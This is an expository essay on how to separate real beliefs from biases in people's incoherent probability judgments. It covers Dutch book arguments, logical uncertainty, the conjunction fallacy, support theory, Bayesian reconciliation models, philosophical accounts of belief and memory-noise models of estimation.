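# Separating Real Beliefs from Biases in Human Probability Judgments

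## What does it mean for a person's probabilities to be incoherent?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People state credences whenever they put a percentage on rain, a diagnosis or an election. Others then rely on those numbers. A statistician asks an engineer how likely a part is to fail, and a hospital asks a doctor about a patient's chances. The designer of an AI system may want it to take its priors, the probabilities it starts from before considering new evidence, from a person. But the numbers a person gives often contradict one another, so anyone who wants to use them has to decide which ones to keep.

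A weather forecaster might say that the chance of rain on day one is 0.4, the chance of rain on day two if day one is wet is 0.8, and the chance of rain on both days is 0.2. By the multiplication rule, the probability of two events together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so the chance of rain on both days should be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The first two figures imply that out of a hundred such pairs of days, forty begin wet and thirty-two of those stay wet, while the third implies that twenty are wet on both days.

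A person's credences are incoherent if no single probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, someone who gives 0.4 to A, 0.8 to B given A, and 0.2 to both A and B is incoherent, because the third number should be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Raising the third to 0.32 would make the set coherent, but so would lowering the first to 0.25 or the second to 0.5, and statisticians have developed several competing methods for choosing among these repairs. Coherence is also a weak requirement, because someone who gives 0.99 to snow in the Sahara tomorrow and 0.01 to no snow there is still coherent.

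### Dutch books

The best-known argument for coherence treats credences as prices for bets. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell bets at the prices those three figures imply, so a ticket that pays $100 if day one is wet costs $40. A bettor who knows nothing about weather can then make three trades. She buys, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if both days are wet. She sells, for $32, a ticket that pays $80 if day one is wet. She also sells, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if day two is wet, but if day one is dry, this bet is canceled and she refunds the $80. Her gains and losses are as follows.

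| Weather | Ticket on both days | Ticket on day one | Conditional ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one dry | −$20 | +$32 | $0 | +$12 |
| Day one wet, day two dry | −$20 | −$48 | +$80 | +$12 |
| Both days wet | +$80 | −$48 | −$20 | +$12 |

The forecaster loses $12 whatever the weather, because the stake is $100 and the gap between 0.32 and 0.20 is 0.12. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of personal probability on this idea in 1937. He defined a person's probability for a claim as the price that person puts on a contract that pays one unit if the claim is true. If no bettor can make a Dutch book against those prices, the prices must obey the ordinary laws of probability: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims add up to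 the probability that one or the other is true.

Philosophers still dispute what this argument shows. It is poor as advice about betting. In *Coherence*, Brian Skyrms points out that a bookmaker may know enough about the customers to profit by posting odds far from his real beliefs, and in unusual cases by posting incoherent odds. Critics have added that a person may never meet a bettor clever enough to exploit the inconsistency. Others note that the value of two bets held together need not equal the sum of their separate values. If the bets pay a sow and a boar, the pair may be worth more than the two animals valued separately, and a hundred pounds of gold may be worth less than a hundred times the value of one pound.

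Skyrms answers by going back to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who used the cunning bettor only to dramatise a deeper fault. Someone whose credences break the laws of probability values the same arrangement differently depending on how it is described. The forecaster above in effect sells a bet on two wet days for $20 under one description and buys it for $32 under another. To answer the objection about sows and gold, Skyrms measures payoffs in utility (how much the outcomes are worth to the person) and adds up utilities instead of goods. A critic can still object by disputing the foundations of utility theory, but must give up more than before to do so.

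On Ramsey's reading, a Dutch book is evidence of inconsistency. It doesn't show which of the forecaster's three numbers is mistaken, or whether any of them is accurate. This reading also assumes that the person could have seen that the two descriptions were of the same thing. The forecaster could have seen this with one multiplication, but for other claims it can take more computation than anyone could do.

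### Logical uncertainty

A coherent set of credences gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what a person already accepts. Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose axioms for personal probability became standard, himself raised this as a difficulty in the 1960s. The value of every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so a person who must bet on a remote digit would have to calculate it first to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the person could win.

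In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) observes that almost anyone asked about the digit of pi in position 10^100 would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. That judgment looks sensible, even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. It reflects logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. Mathematicians work with this kind of uncertainty all the time. Before testing a very large number N for divisors, they can reasonably give it a probability of about 1/ln(N) of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number of a hundred digits, although strict coherence permits only 0 or 1.

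So a person can be incoherent without having made a real mistake. A standard for reasoners with limited time has to be weaker than coherence, and Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed one in 2016, called logical induction. They kept the bookmaker but limited what the bookmaker can do. In Yuan's summary, no bettor whose strategy a computer can run efficiently may win unlimited money from the reasoner without also risking unlimited money. A reasoner that met this condition could be wrong about many individual digits of pi, but if about a tenth of the remote digits are sevens, it could not forever give each one a probability of 0.3 of being a seven, because a simple betting strategy would keep making money from it.

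The paper also shows that an algorithm can meet the condition. Oscar Cunningham sketches how in a comment on Yuan's post. The algorithm simulates all the efficient bettors and combines them, with weights, into a single super-bettor. It then finds and outputs a set of probabilities at which the super-bettor would place no bet. Such a set always exists because the construction admits only bettors whose stakes change smoothly as the prices change. The resulting probabilities come to reflect patterns in mathematics long before anyone has proved the statements involved. However, the guarantees are about what happens eventually, so they give little help in judging one person's three numbers at a particular time.

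### The conjunction fallacy

If people were incoherent only because deduction takes time and effort, their contradictions would occur mostly where the deductions are long. But psychologists have found large contradictions where the deduction takes one step. In the most famous case, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictitious woman called Linda to their subjects. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

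Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that 85 percent of 142 undergraduates judged the feminist bank teller more probable. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy and attribute it to representativeness. People asked how probable something is tend to judge how well it fits a picture they have in mind, and a feminist bank teller fits the picture of Linda better than a bank teller does. When some subjects ranked eight statements about Linda by probability and others ranked them by resemblance, the two sets of average ranks correlated at 0.98. When subjects knew only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, and had no sketch of her personality, almost all of them avoided the error.

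Subjects may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no error. Much of the 1983 article consists of attempts to rule out such readings and make the correct answer easier to see. In a second problem, about a health survey of men in British Columbia, subjects estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack and how many were both over 55 and had had one.

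| Version | Respondents | Share judging the conjunction more probable or more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda: pick one statement for a chance to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
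| Linda: rate each statement | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |
| Heart attacks: estimate percentages | 147 undergraduates | 65% |
| Heart attacks: estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 undergraduates | 25% |
| Heart attacks: the same, after also estimating how many are over 55 | 360 undergraduates | 11% |

The spread from 85 to 11 percent matters as much as the top figure. Giving concrete counts and prompting people to think about both groups removes most of the error in the heart-attack problem, but the error in the Linda problem was much harder to reduce. Subject expertise didn't prevent the error in a medical version. When Tversky and Kahneman had internists rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91 percent ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely member of the pair. The most charitable interpretation is that they took a single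 symptom to be the patient's only one. That is ruled out for at least the physicians who were asked how they had read the question, since 60 of the 62 said they had taken the symptom to be one among those the patient had.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attacked this line of research, claiming that "biases are not biases". Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that judgments of frequency also show large, systematic biases. In one of their earlier studies, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first, but the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7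 for words with "n" in sixth place. It is hard to blame the word "probability" for this result, since the question did not contain it. Still, the heart-attack figures show that the format of a question can account for much of the error.

### Unpacking an event into its parts

Contradictions also appear when someone describes the same event in more or less detail. To explain them, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a model in *Support Theory* (1994). Its starting point is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different numbers. Each description H has a degree of support, s(H), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of H as against an alternative A is

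P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

The crucial assumption is that a broad description, such as "death from an accident", usually has less support than the combined support of the specific cases it covers, such as "death from a traffic accident" and "death from drowning". This happens because listing the cases reminds people of ones they had forgotten and makes the ones they remembered more vivid.

This account predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 1, because the same two quantities appear in both fractions. When there are more than two, it predicts a total above 1. Suppose four outcomes each have a support of 1, but "one of the other three" has a support of only 2 when the three aren't listed individually. Each outcome then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and the four probabilities add up to 4/3.

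In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested both predictions on physicians and medical students. They gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that the man would die in hospital, that he would leave hospital but die within a year, that he would live between one and ten years, or that he would live longer than ten. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent. Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164 percent. Fourth-year medical students in Toronto judged the same man's chance either of surviving the hospital stay or of dying during it. Their average answers were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99.

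Each physician gave only one number, so none gave contradictory answers. But the researchers assigned the outcomes at random, so the four groups should have held similar opinions on average, and those average opinions are inconsistent with each other. A second experiment suggests how such a gap could matter in patient care. Physicians at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above," and gave the last category 50 percent. Another group saw three more diagnoses listed, and gave those three plus the remainder a total of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second.

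Asking about a particular diagnosis may hint that it is likely, and Redelmeier and colleagues concede that this may contribute to the effect. But they note that the Tel Aviv physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes, and that a general tendency to inflate whatever one is asked about would have pushed the two-way total above 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, found exceptions to the two-way result, with pairs of complementary judgments adding up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. Support theory does not allow this, so the paper proposed an extension of it. The unpacking effect itself continues to appear in new studies. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study about travel choices, people gave higher estimates of carbon dioxide emissions when a description was broken into its components.

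### Motivated belief

Some errors depend on what a person wants to be true. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this in the 1990s using a lawsuit over a road accident. They randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both sides the same case file, and offered a reward for correctly predicting what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants. The gap was considerably smaller when participants learned their role only after reading the file, which suggests that knowing their role had affected how they read the evidence. In a later experiment, having participants list the weaknesses of their own case narrowed the gap a good deal, while warning them about the bias did little.

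A participant in such a study may hold coherent credences at every moment and still be inconsistent over time. Before the roles are drawn, a sensible person would predict the same award whichever role comes up, since the draw has no bearing on the judge. After the draw, the participant's prediction changes. Skyrms describes a Dutch book that the philosopher David Lewis constructed for cases like this. If a person's rule for revising credences departs from their earlier credences conditional on the new information, a bettor who knows the rule can place the same conditional bet in two ways, once before the news and once after, at different prices. Real litigants do not announce such a rule, so the argument shows an inconsistency in their thinking more than a risk of losing money.

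### Would the missing fact remove the error?

Someone who wants to use another person's credences can roughly separate these cases by supplying the logical fact the person lacked and seeing whether the error goes away. In the pi case, the error goes away as soon as the bettor sees a proof that the digit is a 3, and the credence of one tenth becomes 1 or 0. Once shown the multiplication, the forecaster will presumably agree that something has to change, even if it is unclear what.

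Tversky and Kahneman came close to running this test on the Linda problem. They showed 58 undergraduates two arguments. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65 percent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. But in a parallel problem about rolls of a coloured die, 76 percent of 88 students picked the valid argument. It is therefore hard to give one verdict on the conjunction fallacy, since explaining the logic can correct the mistake in one setting but not in another.

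This test needs care because a person may correct one answer after an explanation and then make the same error in the next problem. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call an error a "fallacy" only if most people, after a suitable explanation, would accept that it was conceptual, that they should have avoided it, and that they would probably have repeated it in similar problems. An error that recurs in every new problem suggests a more stable cause than one overlooked fact.

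One can still reasonably hold that all incoherence is logical uncertainty that the person has not yet resolved. No one can check every new credence against all the others. Tversky and Kahneman found that naive subjects generally accept the conjunction rule in the abstract but don't treat it as decisive for Linda, which is a way of missing a consequence of a rule they accept. When a group of physicians saw their own violations, they did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The fall from 65 to 11 percent in the heart-attack problem also fits the view that the subjects had the right beliefs all along and merely failed to connect them.

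On this view, a person repairs incoherence by treating each newly noticed implication as evidence. Suppose someone gives 0.7 to the claim that a café will win a prize in 2030 and 0.7 to the claim that it will be open in 2030, and treats the claims as independent. The first implies the second. Ruling out the impossible combination and rescaling the rest gives coherent probabilities of 0.62 for the prize and 0.89 for being open. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption of independence, however. If someone starts with five independent claims at 0.7 each, then notices that each implies the next, the same procedure raises the last claim to 0.99. That credence is coherent but shouldn't be trusted, because the person has learned nothing about the world.

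The experimental findings are also hard to explain as missed deductions alone. A missed deduction could explain why a person is wrong about Linda, but not why the answers follow resemblance so closely. The Tel Aviv physicians were not missing any logical fact. Each of them knew that a patient who does not live more than ten years dies sooner, and the students' answers for two outcomes added up to almost exactly 100%. In the lawsuit experiment, participants on both sides had the same file and could see that the assignment of roles was no evidence about the award. Random variation in people's answers might account for some of the contradictions in these studies, but it would not by itself make plaintiffs expect larger awards than defendants do.

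A defender can reply that resemblance, vividness and hope are only shortcuts, which people would drop if they thought for long enough. This may be true of an ideal thinker, but it stretches "logical uncertainty" to cover any error that unlimited reflection would cure. It also blurs a difference that matters in practice. Someone who adopts a friend's guess about a digit of pi can improve it by computing the digit, but if they adopt a plaintiff's forecast of the award, it will still be too high however long they compute.

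## Is there a true belief behind what a person says?

Anyone correcting a plaintiff's forecast of the award has to decide what to correct it towards. One option is the forecast a neutral, well-informed stranger would make. Another is the plaintiff's own opinion with the error removed, but this makes sense only if the plaintiff has an underlying probability, meaning a coherent credence behind the stated one. Some statisticians have built a model on the assumption that people have one. Several accounts of belief in philosophy and psychology imply that this assumption is partly or wholly false.

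### A model borrowed from surveying

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) proposed treating a person's stated probabilities like a surveyor's measurements. If a surveyor measures the three angles of a triangular field and they add up to 181 degrees, the measurements must be wrong, because a triangle's angles add up to 180. The surveyor then uses geometry to estimate the true angles. With stated probabilities, the person's mind is the measuring instrument and the laws of probability take the place of geometry. The weather forecaster with three inconsistent figures is one of the paper's examples.

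In their notation, A stands for the events in question, such as rain tomorrow. The subject has coherent probabilities π for those events but states probabilities q, which may be incoherent. An investigator, N, sees only q and tries to infer π from it. N is coherent, and may be another person or the subject thinking more carefully. Three probability distributions describe what N thinks before hearing q.

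| Distribution | What N is judging | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | The world | How likely N thinks rain is |
| p(π given A) | The subject as a judge of the world | What N expects the forecaster to believe if tomorrow will be wet, and if it will be dry |
| p(q given π) | The subject as a reporter of his own beliefs | How far N expects the forecaster's answer to stray from the belief |

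Multiplying the three gives N's probability for every combination of weather, belief and statement. This assumes that once N knows what the forecaster believes, knowing the weather would not help N predict what the forecaster will say. Anything the forecaster has noticed about tomorrow can affect the answer only through the belief. The assumption would fail if a hunch could change the answer without being part of π.

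### Estimating the belief or estimating the weather

N can use the forecaster's answer for two purposes. In what Lindley and colleagues call the internal approach, N wants to know what the forecaster believes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives

p(π given q) ∝ p(q given π) × p(π),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and p(π) is N's opinion about the belief before hearing the answer. In the external approach, N wants to know whether it will rain and treats the answer as evidence:

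p(A given q) ∝ p(q given A) × p(A).

The paper works through an example in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of one half and positive above it. N initially thinks rain is as likely as not. N expects the forecaster's belief to average 1 on this scale when rain is coming and −1 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. N also expects the stated number to differ from the belief by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster then says the probability of rain is 0.67, which is 0.7 in log-odds.

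To estimate the belief, N takes a weighted average of the statement and the belief N would have expected anyway. The variances are 1 for the belief and 0.25 for the reporting error, so the statement gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the expected belief gets the remaining 0.2. Having heard the forecast, N gives rain a probability of 0.75, so the expected belief is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 in log-odds, which is also a probability of 0.66, so N concludes that the forecaster believes almost exactly what he said.

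The 0.75 in that calculation answers the external question. This forecaster is much more likely to state log-odds of 0.7 before a wet day than before a dry one. To get the probability of rain, N multiplies 0.7 by the gap between the two averages, 2, and divides by the combined variance, 1.25. This gives log-odds of 1.12, or a probability of 0.75. For a stated probability of 0.82, the same method gives estimates of 0.80 for the belief and 0.92 for the chance of rain.

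N can hold both figures without contradiction because N thinks the forecaster is too cautious. Lindley and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a meteorologist always says 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one. N should be certain of rain after hearing 0.6, even though the meteorologist may sincerely believe the probability is 0.6. The two approaches give the same number only if N would have adopted the forecaster's coherent probability after learning it.

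The choice between the approaches therefore affects which errors N can remove. The internal approach corrects only errors that arise between the belief and the statement. If a plaintiff sincerely expects a high award because he read the file in a way that favors his own side, the internal approach leaves that expectation largely unchanged. The external approach would lower it, provided N knows how plaintiffs' forecasts tend to compare with awards.

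N can also follow the external approach without mentioning beliefs, by judging how often the forecaster would say 0.67 before wet days and before dry days. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes a common suggestion of this kind. If it rains on only 20 percent of the days to which a forecaster gives 30 percent, users should perhaps read his 30 percent as 20. It also shows that a coherent forecaster expects his stated probabilities to match the frequencies, so he would not expect to need this correction.

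### Who checks the investigator?

Lindley and colleagues raise the most obvious philosophical objection themselves. They allow the subject to be incoherent but require N, who may be the same person, to be coherent. If people are fallible, it seems unreasonable to assume that any N is coherent. And if the subject does have access to a coherent N, it is unclear why he gave inconsistent answers.

They reply that someone has to be coherent for the procedure to work. If N's three distributions were incoherent, N would have to reconcile them before using them. That would require a second investigator, whose distributions might require a third, and so on unless coherence is assumed at some stage. They consider this assumption reasonable because a person who makes careless judgments can often find and fix the inconsistencies later, after more reflection and perhaps with pencil and paper. N can also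 use the same distributions for many problems, so N has to do the careful work only once.

This is a fair defence of the procedure, since any method of correction has to assume something. But coherence does not make N right about the subject. Suppose a second investigator agrees with N about everything except the reporting error, and thinks its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5. The same arithmetic puts the forecaster's belief at about 0.63. Both investigators are coherent and have heard the same statement. They would also disagree about the chance of rain, but a long enough record of forecasts and weather would show whose model better described what the forecaster says before wet and dry days. Their disagreement about the belief is much harder to settle, because neither can observe it. A surveyor can measure an angle again and average the readings, but Lindley and colleagues point out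 that a person asked the same question twice is likely to remember the first answer.

Other statisticians immediately found further difficulties with the model. Simon French suggested that N's opinion of the subject might depend on N's own view of the event. If the two have usually agreed in the past, N will expect the subject's belief to be close to N's own. Lindley and colleagues answered that their model allows for some of this agreement, and that information the two share might explain the rest. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, called the paper seminal but thought the full Bayesian method hard to use, because N has to supply the distributions and the calculations become complicated. The external approach has met fewer difficulties. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* applies it to several people who each estimate an unknown quantity and say how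 uncertain they are.

### Does each person have only one coherent self?

The model assumes that π exists. In *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, Brown and Lindley (1978) asked whether it does, that is, whether a real, incoherent person contains a coherent one he would wish to be, and whether there is only one.

Their argument for a single coherent self begins with a hypothetical newborn who gives equal probability to everything the world might contain and revises those probabilities correctly with every experience. After years of evidence, the starting probabilities would hardly matter, so the person's history would determine one correct set of credences at any moment, apart from differences in body chemistry. A radio announcement of life on Mars would mean nothing to the infant, would convince a child who had not yet learned to be sceptical, and would have some intermediate effect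 on an adult.

The argument is weakest where people most need help with their probabilities. A lifetime of evidence may settle how often it rains in April, but it reveals much less about what one judge will award in one lawsuit, so the starting point still matters there. Giving equal probability to everything is also ambiguous, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show what an ideal reasoner with the plaintiff's experiences would believe. The plaintiff has never done that reasoning, so it is odd to call the result his belief.

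Brown and Lindley also consider the alternative that several sets of credences may be equally acceptable for one person. Suppose a person estimates Cambridge's chance of winning the Boat Race in several ways and gets answers between 0.3 and 0.5. The person can rule out anything outside that range, but if nothing narrows it further, every way of reaching an answer within it is equally good. Brown and Lindley find this alarming because decision advisers would have little advice left to give. Their concern is a reason to hope for a unique answer, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

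### Belief as a disposition to bet

Whether there is a definite π to find depends on what a belief is. We can test an account of belief on a second example from Lindley and colleagues, in which someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3. If the event is rain, the forecaster has answered the same question in two wordings, because a 0.3 chance of staying dry implies a 0.7 chance of rain. The model treats 0.6 and 0.7 as imperfect readings of one belief and averages them in log-odds, which gives 0.65. If the errors in the readings are independent, the average has half the variance of either one.

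De Finetti's betting prices offer a way to define belief by the bets a person will accept. Ramsey similarly took a degree of belief to be a disposition to act, measured roughly by the odds a person would accept. On this account, a person who will buy or sell at only one price has an exact degree of belief. But the forecaster has two prices. He will sell a $100 ticket on rain for $60 and a $100 ticket on a dry day for $30, so a bettor can buy both for $90 and collect $100 whatever happens. He is really disposed to trade at both prices, but not at 0.65. Nau describes de Finetti's subjective probabilities as coherent bet prices, and by that definition this forecaster does not yet have a probability of rain.

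The account gives a different result if a person is allowed different buying and selling prices. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) criticised theories that promise exact measurement of personal probabilities and proposed upper and lower probabilities instead. Perhaps the forecaster would pay at most $60 for a ticket on rain and at most $30 for a ticket on a dry day. Buying the dry ticket for $30 has the same consequences as selling a rain ticket for $70, so his belief would be a range from 0.6 to 0.7, and each wording would have elicited one end of it. Nobody could make a Dutch book against him, because he would never sell a rain ticket for less than $70. His answers would need no correction, and averaging them would add a precision that his belief lacks.

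But answers that add up to more than 1 could be read as selling prices in the same way, so this reading needs a check on which side of each bet the person would take. Nau shows that even a coherent person's prices for some bets may only limit the price of another bet to a range. For example, someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain on Saturday and 0.5 to rain on Sunday could coherently give anything from 0.1 to 0.5 to rain on both days.

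Ramsey saw that bets measure belief imperfectly, because people may enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. Skyrms gives the example of a bookmaker who posts odds far from his real beliefs. This case is hard to describe if the bookmaker's beliefs are nothing more than the odds he posts.

### Belief as the best interpretation of a person

The American philosopher Donald Davidson considered how someone could interpret a speaker using only the speaker's words, actions and surroundings. The interpreter must work out what the speaker believes and what the words mean at the same time. Davidson argued that this is possible only if the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right, an assumption known as the principle of charity. David Lewis argued similarly that an interpreter should credit people with roughly the beliefs they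 ought to have, given their life history. On this kind of view, a person's beliefs are whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to them.

Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, applies Davidson's ideas to statistics and argues that coherence alone does not make a set of numbers beliefs. In his example, a man called Joe goes to football matches and writes down which shots go in. If his wife Jane found a notebook of consistent probability calculations that never mentioned football, she could not tell from it what he believed about the game. To interpret him, she has to assume that he is mostly right about the shots, which is charity. She also has to connect his words to matches that other people can see, which Davidson called triangulation. Sumpter regards asking experts for their opinions before a statistical study as charity turned into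 a procedure, since the statistician assumes the experts are largely reasonable and right.

A charitable interpreter would first look for a way to make sense of both of the forecaster's answers. Perhaps by "rain" he meant steady rain, and by "dry" he meant a day without a drop. Then 0.6 and 0.3 are coherent beliefs that leave 0.1 for drizzle. The interpreter can check this by asking him, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their physicians.

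If his reply rules out the charitable reading, the interpreter has to attribute a mistake to him. His other forecasts, his clothes and his plans for the day may favour one of the two answers. On this account, his belief has a definite value only so far as the evidence about him as a whole singles one out. If that evidence fits 0.6 and 0.7 equally well, there is no further fact about which one he really believes.

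The account also makes the result depend on the interpreter's standards. An interpreter who must assume people are as reasonable as possible will tend to explain away a bias as a misunderstanding. Two interpreters with different ideas of what is reasonable may attribute different beliefs to the same person. Anyone using this method to separate belief from error would therefore have to decide beforehand, at least in part, what counts as an error.

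### Belief in separate fragments

Lewis later gave up the assumption that a person's beliefs form one system. He recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never put the three beliefs together, because different ones guided him on different occasions. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker likewise held that a person can be in several belief states at once, each consistent within itself. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have since described such a mind in terms of the information available to it for each task. For example, many people can say immediately whether "dreamt" is a word, but cannot use that knowledge to think of an English word that ends in "mt".

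On this account, each fragment may have a definite credence even though the person as a whole has none. The forecaster's 0.6 could come from a fragment activated by the word "rain", and his 0.7 from one activated by "dry". He sincerely believes both, and neither fragment has a credence of 0.65, the average of the two.

A case from Brown and Lindley suggests what a better repair might look like, although it concerns values and not probabilities. A senior official was helping an American agency weigh the possible harms of nuclear waste. He judged one death to be as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and one "sub-normal" child, in the report's wording, to be as bad as two deaths. These judgments imply that one such child is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when he compared the two directly, he put the figure at 1.1. He had thought about population growth when comparing sterility with death, and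 about personal anguish when comparing sterility with the birth of the child. Once he saw this, he considered both in every comparison and resolved the inconsistency without much difficulty. Averaging 40 and 1.1 would have ignored the reasons they differed. If people's beliefs are fragmented, the best correction may be to help them consider the fragments together and then ask again.

The account's weakness is that one can always suppose another fragment. If the forecaster's answer changed slightly with each new wording, he would need a fragment for every wording, and it would be simpler to say that he makes up his answers as he goes.

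### Belief as an answer made on the spot

The psychologist Lawrence Phillips came close to that view in *The 'true probability' problem* (1970), which urged scientists to give up the idea of a "true" or "objective" probability. He thought that people make a probability judgment by starting with a feeling of uncertainty, which internal decision processes translate into a number. Memory, experience and features of the task can influence the feeling, the translation or both. On this view a judgment cannot be wrong, though it can be more or less closely related to the task. Ramsey had refused to measure belief by feeling, arguing that people have hardly any feeling about the things they are surest of.

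A stronger version of the view holds that the person has no settled opinion to translate into a number. The question brings some considerations to mind, and the person forms an answer from them. Support theory fits this picture well because it attaches probabilities to descriptions of events. On this view, the forecaster had no numerical belief about rain until someone asked him. He formed one answer when asked about "rain" and another when asked about "dry", and the investigator constructed a third number, 0.65. The internal approach has no belief to recover here, but the external approach still works because N can learn how this forecaster's answers to each wording relate to the weather.

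People don't construct all their credences in this way. Lindley and colleagues compare a coin with a thumbtack. Most people give heads a probability of 0.5, and further thought is unlikely to change their minds. But their probability that a thumbtack will land on its head can vary widely with how they think about the problem. Someone who gives 0.5 for the coin whether asked about heads or tails, and who bets accordingly, has a definite belief on any of these accounts. Most judgments people want from experts, such as the chance of an energy crisis or the size of an award, are more like the one about the thumbtack.

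## How much human incoherence is only noise?

A person whose probability for the thumbtack changes every time they think about it may still have a definite belief, if their answers scatter around one value. This scatter is noise, meaning random variation in judgment each time the same question is asked. Two models of judgment imply that averaging a person's repeated answers would still give incoherent probabilities, even though a single coherent set underlies them. If either model is right, an investigator could infer the underlying probabilities from the incoherent answers.

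### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people estimate probabilities by counting. To judge how often it rains, a person recalls a number of days, counts the rainy ones and divides by the total. Each time the person reads a memory there is a small chance, d, of a mistake, so that a dry day counts as rainy or a rainy day as dry. Let P(A) be the answer the person would give with perfect recall. Then

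average estimate of A = (1 − 2d)P(A) + d.

If d is 0.1, an event with an underlying probability of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.14, and one with a probability of 0.90 gets 0.82. The mistakes don't cancel because one kind has more opportunities to occur. If 5 days in 100 were rainy, the person would on average misread 9.5 dry days as rainy and only half a rainy day as dry. The two kinds of mistake balance only when the probability is one half. In this model, random error alone produces conservatism, the long-known tendency for people's estimates to fall too far from the ends of the scale.

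The model also explains why judgments of two complementary events tend to add up to 1, since one estimate rises by as much as the other falls. With four exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the total should be 1 + 2d. This fits the general pattern in the heart-attack case, where the averages totaled about 100 percent for two outcomes and 164 percent for four. But a total of 164 percent requires d to be 0.32, which would mean that the physicians misread almost a third of their memories. If d were 0.1, the total would be only 120 percent. The model also doesn't explain why a longer list of diagnoses lowered the estimated probability of gastroenteritis, because the chance of misreading a case of gastroenteritis should not depend on which other diagnoses are listed.

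### Sums in which the errors cancel

The model's more distinctive predictions are about combinations of judgments. Suppose the second column below gives a person's underlying probabilities for a random day, and d is again 0.1.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wind | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rain and wind | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rain or wind, or both | 0.60 | 0.58 |
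| Rain without wind | 0.20 | 0.26 |

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal 0 by the laws of probability. The average estimates satisfy this too, since 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.34 − 0.58 = 0. Each estimate contains one added d, and the expression adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the added d's cancel. This leaves (1 − 2d) times the original expression, which is 0.

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) must also equal 0, because a rainy day is either windy or not. Here the estimates give 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. The expression adds two estimates and subtracts one, which leaves a single d. So the model predicts that people's estimates will, on average, obey the first law and break the second by d, the rate at which people misread memories.

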